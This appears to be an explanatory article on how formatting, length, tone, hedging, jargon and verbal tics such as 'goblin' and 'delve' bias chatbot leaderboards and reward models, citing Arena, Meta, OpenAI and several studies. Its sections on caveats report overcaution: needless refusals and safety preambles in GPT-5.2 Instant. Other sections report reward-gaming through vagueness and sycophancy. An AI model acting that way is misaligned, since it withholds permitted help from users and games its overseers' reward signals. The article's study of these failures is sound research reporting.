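When Li and colleagues first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. They warn that the method relies on observational data, so it can't rule out other causes. For example, a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, so style control may subtract some of the real improvement along with the effect of length.

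### How much did formatting help Maverick?

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, and it ranked far above the released version. The evidence only partly supports the inference that formatting won the votes.

With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, with 1307 points. The drop from 1417 doesn't measure the effect of style, because the two scores come from separate fits and only scores from the same fit can be compared. Even the fall of three places may reflect a small change, since neighbouring models often had nearly equal scores. But fifth is still far above the released version's 32nd place. If length, headers, bold type and lists had accounted for the whole advantage, removing their average effect should have brought the two versions much closer together.

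Tone may explain some of the rest. In a later analysis, Arena (formerly LMArena) also adjusted its ranking for the number of emoji and for tone, which a language model rated from very negative to very positive. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in this ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This evidence is also observational, and a chatbot may sound more cheerful when it has done what the user asked.

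Faulty hosting may also explain the gap. Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, attributed the released model's uneven quality to hosting services that had not yet set it up properly. That probably wasn't the main reason for its low rank. In September 2025, five months after the launch, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranked 13 models on a separate voting site, and the released Maverick shared last place with o4-mini. By then the hosting services had had time to fix their problems, although many of Maverick's opponents were newer.

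The experimental version remained popular with voters after launch week. A sample ranking that LMArena calculated without style control, from votes cast between April and July 2025, placed it in the top ten, about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The public statements do not describe how Meta trained the experimental version. They are consistent with using a reward model fitted to voters' preferences, or with a simpler method, such as training on demonstrations written in a lively style.

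### How the site ranks models in 2026

Arena still fits a Bradley–Terry model to anonymous votes. Its *FAQ* says that votes cast after the models' names appear do not count. The site publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, lists the style-controlled version as the default view for text. Gemini 4 Carbon led that ranking on October 28, 2026, with 1,528 points.

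Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several further corrections. Since May 2026 the fit has included terms for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of comparison and for the advantage a model gets when earlier answers in the conversation came from the same company. Since September 2025 the site has marked a score as preliminary if the model was anonymous during testing and has not collected enough votes since its release. The site now shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position, which makes it easier to see when a difference of three places means little.

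Some newer rankings depend less on people's opinion of a single answer. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, uses signals from longer tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. AutoEvals, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to July 2026, instead ranks models with reward models based on millions of votes. Its rankings could inherit any preference for formatting in those votes unless its designers correct for it.

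### Format preferences in people and reward models

Before Llama 4, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared preferred and rejected answers in about 50,000 votes from the same site. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. People also tended to choose answers with bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4, judging a different set of answers, usually favoured these features more strongly than people did. It also favoured emoji and links, which people did not. The human votes are therefore some evidence against emoji as the reason for Maverick's success, although they were cast earlier and on other models' answers.

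Zhang and colleagues also made pairs of answers that differed in only one feature, because comparing whole answers cannot show that formatting caused the choice. For example, they removed the bold type from an answer and changed nothing else. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each judge preferred the formatted version, counting ties as half. Each figure comes from 200 pairs, and all the judges except GPT-4 Turbo are openly available models.

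| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 |

Nearly all of the reward models favoured bold type, but they showed no common preference about emoji. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately and then combines the scores, was close to neutral on lists and emoji. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, favoured bold type less than the original did but favoured lists more.

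### Implanting a preference with a few hundred examples

Next, the team tested how little data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every answer with the relevant formatting from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted answer always won. They trained a new reward model on each mixture.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists |
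|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500. This is an extreme case, because the rest of the data had no formatted answers to counteract those examples. In ordinary data, a few hundred one-sided examples would compete with many mixed ones. Still, the result shows that a rare feature needs very few examples to acquire a large weight.

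Selecting answers with a biased reward model then makes the favoured feature common. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If a fifth of a model's answers contain a list, and the reward model always scores those highest, the answer chosen from eight samples will contain a list 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). A better argument or a corrected fact is much harder to find by sampling than a list.

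Training can compound this selection. In iterative DPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the best and worst before writing the next batch. Each batch therefore starts with more formatting than the one before. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy on 60,000 prompts in a single batch and another on the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000. After one round, the second policy used about as much bold type and as many lists as the first did after all 60,000, and it used more in later rounds. PPO, which also trains on the policy's newest answers, led to more formatting than the single batch too.

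Deleting formatted answers from the preference data removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model worse. The alternative was to train a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting. Together, they are trained to predict which answer people prefer, while an extra term pushes the quality output toward zero correlation with the amount of formatting. Developers then discard the formatting output. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after removing pairs in which formatting might have influenced the label.

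| Reward model | Prefers bold type | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The two-output model lost almost no accuracy. However, these tests evaluated only the reward model, and the length experiments showed that a corrected reward can still push a policy toward another unwanted behaviour.

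Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) asked in *Style Outweighs Substance* whether the preferences of AI judges translate into progress on more concrete measures of alignment. They concluded that the judges give style the most weight.

### When readers want structure

When two answers have the same content, preferring the formatted one can be reasonable because formatting can make an answer easier to read. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a table makes prices easier to compare. A neutral score of 50% is therefore not obviously the right target for the paired tests above. Zhang and colleagues also found clearer failures, in which bold type led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content.

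Votes on Scale AI's site suggest that ordinary users value presentation. Most of them voted only a few times, during conversations they were already having. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Models that often returned plain text, such as OpenAI's o3, tended to rank lower. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but adjusting for length and loading time as well returned it to ninth.

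Readers' preferences also depend on the request. In Arena's analysis of tone, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer one that fully plays along. In August 2025, Arena also found that style affected votes differently in its search ranking, so it made the version without style control the default there.

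A policy trained on average preferences can easily miss these distinctions. If a reward model has learned that bold type adds a little to the score of any answer, training will add more bold type everywhere, including in a letter of condolence or a one-line reply. Style control has a similar limitation, because it applies the same weight to a feature across all the prompts in a ranking. A chatbot that uses lists only for instructions gets the same deduction per list as one that uses them for everything. The correction can reduce the advantage of heavy formatting, but it can't show which chatbot formats its answers appropriately.

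## Hedging, vagueness and false confidence

Useless caveats are harder to spot than excessive length or bold type, because a caveat's usefulness depends on how often the answers containing it are wrong. Honest doubt appears more often when the model is more likely to be wrong, while a hedging tic appears regardless.

### A test for useless caveats

A developer can tell the two apart by collecting answers to questions with known solutions, sorting them by whether they contain a hedge, and comparing the error rates. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong.

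| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged answers | 250 | 800 |
| Wrong among the hedged | 150 (60%) | 160 (20%) |
| Unhedged answers | 750 | 200 |
| Wrong among the unhedged | 50 (7%) | 40 (20%) |

A reader who checks only Model A's 250 hedged answers will find three quarters of its mistakes. Model B's hedges are unrelated to whether its answers are right, so checking its hedged answers is no better than checking answers at random.

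Error rates for answers with and without caveats should be compared within one kind of question. Suppose a chatbot recommends a doctor after every medical answer and never adds a caveat in geography. If it gets 30% of medical questions and 5% of geography questions wrong, its caveats look informative overall, but they don't help a patient decide which medical answers to doubt. Whether a caveat makes sense also depends on the stakes. It may be worth adding to a drug dose with a 3% chance of being wrong, but not to film trivia with a 10% chance.

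This test can't detect vagueness. An answer that only says exercise is good for people will almost never be wrong, with or without a hedge. Vagueness needs a separate measure of how specific the answer is.

### When a hedge should pay

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guide to how its models should behave, ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

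Giving each outcome a score shows when a model should hedge. Take the scores 1, 0.8, 0, −0.5 and −1, which are invented but follow OpenAI's order, and let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected scores are

confident answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

hedged answer: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.5,

no answer: 0.

The confident answer scores best when p is above about 0.71, the hedged answer when p is between 0.38 and 0.71, and no answer when p is below 0.38. Other scores would move these thresholds. But if hedging lowers the score of a right answer, it can improve the expected score only by raising the score of a wrong one.

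The examples in the *Model Spec* follow the same logic. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a code that a program calculates from the text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so OpenAI wants the model to state it directly and counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. The model is unlikely to have memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

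In another example, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. Stating a motive as fact is a violation, and so is replying only that the reasons are hard to know. The model should pass on what reports suggest and add that neither company has confirmed it.

### Reward models that punish doubt

Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models rank answers in this order, but left out the option of not answering. They used questions from four benchmarks covering mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and the same five reward models as in their length experiment. The plain version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

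Reward models usually scored a wrong answer lower when it was hedged, though they should score it higher. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the plain wrong answer scored higher than the hedged one more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged answer higher on only 0.7% of the mathematics questions. The exception was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored the hedged answer higher 62.6% of the time on one benchmark.

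The reward models were also less accurate at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one when only the correct answer was hedged. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for the old DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. With rewards like these, hedging doesn't increase a model's reward at any value of p.

A reward model might reasonably give hedged answers lower scores on questions it can answer correctly. Fein and colleagues therefore separated the questions each reward model got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often each model scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version on MMLU. The last two columns show the results after a correction.

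| Reward model | Questions it got right | Questions it got wrong | Right, corrected | Wrong, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 64.1% | 48.6% | 58.3% | 39.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99.5% | 95.4% | 62.7% | 41.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 99.8% | 98.7% | 69.6% | 49.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95.8% | 82.3% | 75.1% | 40.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 99.7% | 98.6% | 65.4% | 33.7% |

Before the correction, the three Skywork models almost always preferred plain answers to hedged ones, whether or not they could answer the question. The correction is the same one used for length, applied to the difference between hedged and plain answers. Afterwards, every model favoured plain answers on questions it got right and was neutral or favoured hedged answers on those it got wrong.

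The correction did not change average accuracy on RewardBench2, but it changed which answer ranked higher in 257 cases. Another language model rated how much uncertainty the answers expressed, from 1 to 10. The average rose from 2.40 for the answers that ranked higher before the correction to 3.29 for those that ranked higher after it. The shift is modest, but it shows that a correction based on one stock phrase also affects hedges in ordinary answers.

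Removing everything related to confidence from a reward model can also remove useful information. In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues labelled each answer as low, medium or high confidence, and measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model got the question right. Removing the directions related to confidence raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose preferences had been more informative to begin with. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.35.

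These experiments tested reward models on short quiz answers but didn't train a chatbot on the results. They still fit the earlier finding that a length penalty slightly raised a model's stated confidence while its accuracy fell.

### Vague answers and needless jargon

A reward model that penalises doubt may still favour vague answers over specific ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often do favour vague answers. The study covered five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Its vague answers touched on many aspects of a topic without giving detail on any.

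To isolate the effect of a feature, the team had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other because a comparison with the original answer would also include any other changes made by rewriting.

The team made 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from the voting site Arena. The questions for sycophancy expressed an opinion, and those for vagueness were about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Recruited participants judged the pairs for four of the features, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed expertise.

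For each pair i, let m_i be 1 if the reward model scores the version with the feature higher and 0 otherwise, and let h_i be the same for the human majority. Then

skew = (1/N) × Σ m_i,

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |m_i − h_i|.

Skew is how often the reward model scores the response with the feature higher, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be miscalibrated. If it scores the response with the feature higher in only the first five of ten pairs, and people prefer that response in only the last five, both have a skew of 50%, but miscalibration is 100%.

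Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data. The models' miscalibration against human preferences averaged 39.4% across five features: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It was above 50% for vagueness and jargon and about 15% for structure. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the longer version in 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people. Three chatbots acting as judges also favoured vague answers more than people did, and they chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

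The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about equally often. Two judges who each chose it at random at that rate would disagree on 19% of pairs (2 × 0.895 × 0.105). The 15% disagreement for structure is only a little better than chance, so it doesn't mean that the reward models distinguished useful lists from unhelpful ones.

The human votes were also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored agreement as 1 for a unanimous vote and 2/3 for a two-to-one vote. Average agreement was 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. Three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would average 75%, although the actual voters could also call a tie, which makes unanimous votes less likely. Much of the miscalibration on those two features may therefore reflect disagreement among people. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 86%, but those voters were the researchers,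 who knew what the study was about.

### Where the preference for jargon comes from

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature predicted which answer a judge chose. The average correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so reward models tended to choose answers with these features, while people had a slight tendency to choose answers without them.

The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer used it, and the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. Technical terms may accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, which would make jargon a spurious feature. The rewritten pairs added the terms without the expertise, and people mostly preferred the plain version.

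Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalize vague answers less because broad statements are hard to prove false. The reward models also strongly favoured structure, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may have been due to formatting. In the example the paper prints, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is continuous prose.

To reduce the miscalibration, the team took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these modified pairs per feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in accuracy on a standard benchmark.

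| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models hadn't favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so training them against these features probably overcorrected. As with many of the length corrections, the team did not train a chatbot on the new reward models to see what its answers were like.

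### Why vagueness can win where doubt loses

The two sets of results are compatible because vagueness and doubt are different properties. Vagueness concerns how much an answer commits to, and a hedge concerns how sure it sounds. Take a question about when a bridge opened:

| | Sounds sure | Admits doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | It opened in 1932. | I think it opened in 1932, but I'm not certain. |
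| Vague | It opened in an era of ambitious engineering. | I'm not sure, but it may be fairly old. |

A specific, hedged answer is more useful than a vague, confident one, but its hedge is a visible flaw, while the vague answer admits no weakness and contains almost nothing that a judge could mark as false. A reward model that has learned to favour signs of expertise could therefore score the vague answer higher. A chatbot trained on those scores would then be rewarded for covering gaps in its knowledge with confident generalities instead of saying that it doesn't know.

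This explanation still needs a direct test. Neither study compared vague and hedged versions of the same answer, and the two studies used different reward models and very different questions.

### Caveats from safety training

If reward models punish doubt, the caveats that users complain about probably have another source. OpenAI's announcement of its new default chat model, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026), suggests that safety training is one. After complaints from users, OpenAI promised fewer needless refusals, caveats and moralizing preambles than in GPT-5.2 Instant.

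In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. GPT-5.2 Instant first says it can't help anyone hit a real target, then lists several safe alternatives, and only then gives the standard formulas. GPT-5.3 Instant asks about the bow, the arrow and the distance, and starts calculating. OpenAI says the older model's preamble came from an attempt to explain its safety boundaries.

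That preamble did not reflect doubt about the physics. In another example from the same announcement, GPT-5.2 Instant names the wrong player as baseball's biggest signing of the 2025–26 offseason, without a caveat. OpenAI picked these examples to show off the new model, so they don't establish how often either fault occurred, but they show that the same model can be both needlessly cautious and falsely confident.

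Slack is unlikely to explain the archery preamble. Safety training probably rewarded this kind of caution, because a grader who looks for harmful answers has little reason to object to an extra warning. Suppose graders deduct 10 points for an answer they consider unsafe and 0.1 for an unnecessary caveat. Adding the caveat then raises the expected score whenever it lowers the chance of the 10-point deduction by more than one percentage point.

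OpenAI's written guidance may have contributed. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company changed its approach to refusals in September 2025 to "safe completion", which was meant to make answers more helpful and more open about safety boundaries. The archery preamble looks like an overdone version of that. I infer this from the model's behaviour, since the announcement doesn't describe how the company trained it.

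The hedging test needs a small change for safety warnings, because they concern harm rather than error. A useful warning should appear more often on more dangerous requests, and one that appears equally often on dangerous and harmless requests is just a habit.

Anthropic has also told its models not to hedge by default. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. It rejects "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help and treats excessive caution as a risk as real as harmful behaviour.

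Claude's constitution also explains how a safety rule could affect behaviour outside the topic it covers. If training taught Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't serve the user, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The problem would then go beyond style. The constitution presents this as Anthropic's current understanding, not as an experimental result.

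### Did the caveats decrease?

OpenAI's announcement gives no count of caveats before and after the update, but it does report fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). On questions in fields such as medicine and law, the hallucination rate fell by 26.8% with web search and 19.7% without it. On conversations that users flagged for errors, it fell by 22.5% with search and 9.6% without.

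A model can make fewer errors overall and still state more of them confidently. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong and it hedges 60 of those. Readers get 40 wrong answers without a warning. If an update reduces the errors to 80 per 1,000 but the model hedges only 10 of them, readers get 70 wrong answers without a warning. The published figures for GPT-5.3 Instant don't separate hedged errors from confident ones, so we don't know whether something like this happened with that model.

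The change may also have reduced safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports that the model's system card, the document in which OpenAI publishes its safety tests, shows some trade-offs. We would expect this if the same training produced both the needless warnings and some of the useful caution, although the drop in warnings and any loss of safety could have separate causes.

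## OpenAI's goblin metaphors

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

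The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. Some users complained that "goblin" was turning up in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. A second investigation found that the word was especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt (instructions the model reads before the conversation) telling the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise".

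The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others ((66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5)). Some of that gap comes from the Nerdy prompt, which asks for playful language. But a third of the mentions were in responses to users who had not chosen Nerdy.

### Finding the reward responsible

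For each reinforcement learning task, OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare the scores of the model's answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that didn't. If it had compared answers across different tasks, the words could have seemed to raise scores only because they were common in fantasy-writing tasks that were scored generously.

The reward signal that OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit. It scored answers that mentioned creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets, while a neutral reward would do so in about half.

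The 76.2% measures how widespread the preference was, not its size, which could have been small. Under the KL formula, a rare word becomes 2.75 times as common at the optimum (a 175% rise) if answers containing it get β × log(2.75) more reward, which is almost exactly β. If β is 0.1, the extra reward needed is about 0.1.

The audit also can't show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or the playfulness it was meant to encourage, because answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways. Training on this reward would produce more goblins in either case. Deleting the goblin from an answer and scoring it again would separate the two effects, as researchers did with bold type.

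### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To check whether the habit was spreading to other answers, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins rose from 1% to 3%, the share of other answers might have risen from 0.01% to 0.03%. This would happen if training had added the same constant to the model's score for "goblin" in every context, because adding a constant to a word's score before scores are converted to probabilities multiplies the word's odds by a fixed factor.

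OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from Nerdy training, and describes a feedback loop that could have strengthened it:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more common in the answers that the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as demonstrations for later training (supervised fine-tuning).
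5. The model becomes more likely to use the word.

Reuse lets small increases compound. Suppose a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its answers, and each round of reinforcement learning multiplies that rate by 2.75. If every new model starts from the original rate, each one ends at about 0.28%. If each starts from the previous model's final rate, the rate rises to 0.28% after one round, 0.76% after two and 2.1% after three.

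The evidence for the fourth step is that OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" used in the same way, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

This evidence doesn't prove transfer, because another reward or a shared batch of training data could have raised both rates. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare the two versions' ordinary answers. OpenAI doesn't report such a test.

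### Goblins in small models

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled version with two small open models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on answers that all mentioned goblins, under one system prompt at a time, and then counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and others.

How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model under the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, where the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher than under the others. When they trained under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. They explain this by a default persona that influences the model's behaviour under every prompt, so training that changes the default also changes behaviour under other prompts. Across 15 prompts and four habits, the habit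 spread less when the model's internal activations under the training prompt were further from those under no prompt (an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other).

This result complicates OpenAI's explanation, because it suggests that training under the Nerdy prompt alone might not spread the habit very far. In a second experiment, training under three specific system prompts produced goblins in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% under others. But when the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. So if OpenAI's reused answers had taught the model to mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt, later Nerdy training could have strengthened the habit under other prompts too.

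The comparison is loose. Zhao and colleagues trained far smaller models to imitate examples that all contained a goblin, while the habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward that only tended to favour the word.

They also tested two ways to contain the habit when training under the "helpful assistant" prompt. One adds a KL penalty for changing the model's answers when there is no system prompt. The other, replay, mixes in answers that the original model gave without a system prompt.

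| Model and method | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, replay | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, replay | 64.7% | 5.4% |

Both methods work even if nobody knows which habit to look for. A developer who wanted a playful personality could use them to keep that personality's side effects out of ordinary answers.

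### What each remedy could fix

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. If former Nerdy users started getting ordinary answers, mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. But retiring the personality only removed the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly. It did not change the model.

The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures. This stops later training from encouraging more goblins but doesn't remove an inherited habit, so OpenAI also filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. Filtering addresses the inherited habit, but it can discard good answers about real animals such as pigeons, and it misses any creature word that isn't on the filter list.

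These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. This is the clearest sign that the habit no longer needed the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 also trained on the Nerdy reward, so it's unclear whether the habit came from the reused examples or the reward itself.

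For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless one is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). Users found the instruction within days of the model's release, and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) suggests that their amusement led OpenAI to publish its explanation.

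An instruction is quick to add and easy to remove, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without it. But an instruction may only partly suppress a trained habit. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to accept harmful requests, and it accepted all of them when it had no system prompt. With a prompt telling it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none.

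### Did the goblins go away?

Outside reports on GPT-5.5 are mixed. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins* describes chat logs from a Google employee in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used the word "goblin" several times in one day. But *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5.5 mentioned no goblins in ten answers to a question about fantasy and adventure, or in ten more with the Codex instructions. Ten answers are too few to rule out a low rate, since a model that mentions goblins in 5% of its answers would mention none in ten answers about 60% of the time.

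It is still unclear whether the filtering worked in later models. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 1, 2026) found few comparable measurements of any tic in the newest releases. It describes a September note in which OpenAI says it worked on stock terminology and awkward phrasing in two GPT-6 models, but the note gives only selected examples, not a general rate.

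### "Delve" and other academic words

The goblin metaphors are the only tic discussed here that a developer has traced to a specific training reward. Researchers outside AI companies can't inspect training rewards, so they have had to look for causes indirectly.

The best-known example is "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts in PubMed for words whose use had jumped between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason. It found 21 such words that ChatGPT-3.5 also overused when it wrote abstracts from summaries of older papers. Of these 21, "delves" had the largest increase, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words.

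They found no sign that the words were unusually common in likely training data, such as Wikipedia and news, or in any regional variety of English. They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words, to test whether human feedback was responsible. The results were inconclusive. When one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, participants chose the other about 58% of the time, possibly because they already associated the word with AI.

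Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), has stronger evidence about other words. They had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue the same 9,853 abstracts, one from before preference training and one from after. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The second version had also received other training, such as learning to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

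They next recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to compare 30 pairs of abstracts that differed in how many of these words they used. After careless participants were excluded, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 ratings favoured the abstract with more of the words. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096 in the Bradley–Terry model. If β were 0.04, as in the earlier study of answer length, this gap would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 11.

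Preference training is therefore a plausible cause of the overuse of such words, but this evidence doesn't establish that it caused the overuse of "delve". Juzek and Ward removed "delve" and other notorious words from the second experiment, and abstracts containing "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, were preferred in only 46.6% of their comparisons.

### Em dashes and "not X but Y"

The cause of chatbots' em dashes is less certain still. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) attributes them to training data full of Markdown, the code that produces headings and lists, and says later training amplified the habit. In its tests of twelve models, instructions to write plain prose removed nearly all headings and lists but left many dashes. Rates ranged from zero in Llama to about 7 per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1's long answers, where even an explicit ban made little difference. These results fit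 that explanation but would also fit others. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints, suggests the dashes may come from edited professional prose in the training data, rewards for setting ideas off clearly, or both.

There is direct evidence that some reward models favour the construction "not X but Y". In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied its Mandarin form in 5,285 answers from five commercial models, which used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers did. They had a language model classify 307 uses with a fixed set of questions, then audited the results. Only four uses were wrong, but 52.8% were unnecessary, usually because nobody had suggested X or because the answer had already dismissed it. By comparison, 33.3% of 33 human uses were unnecessary.

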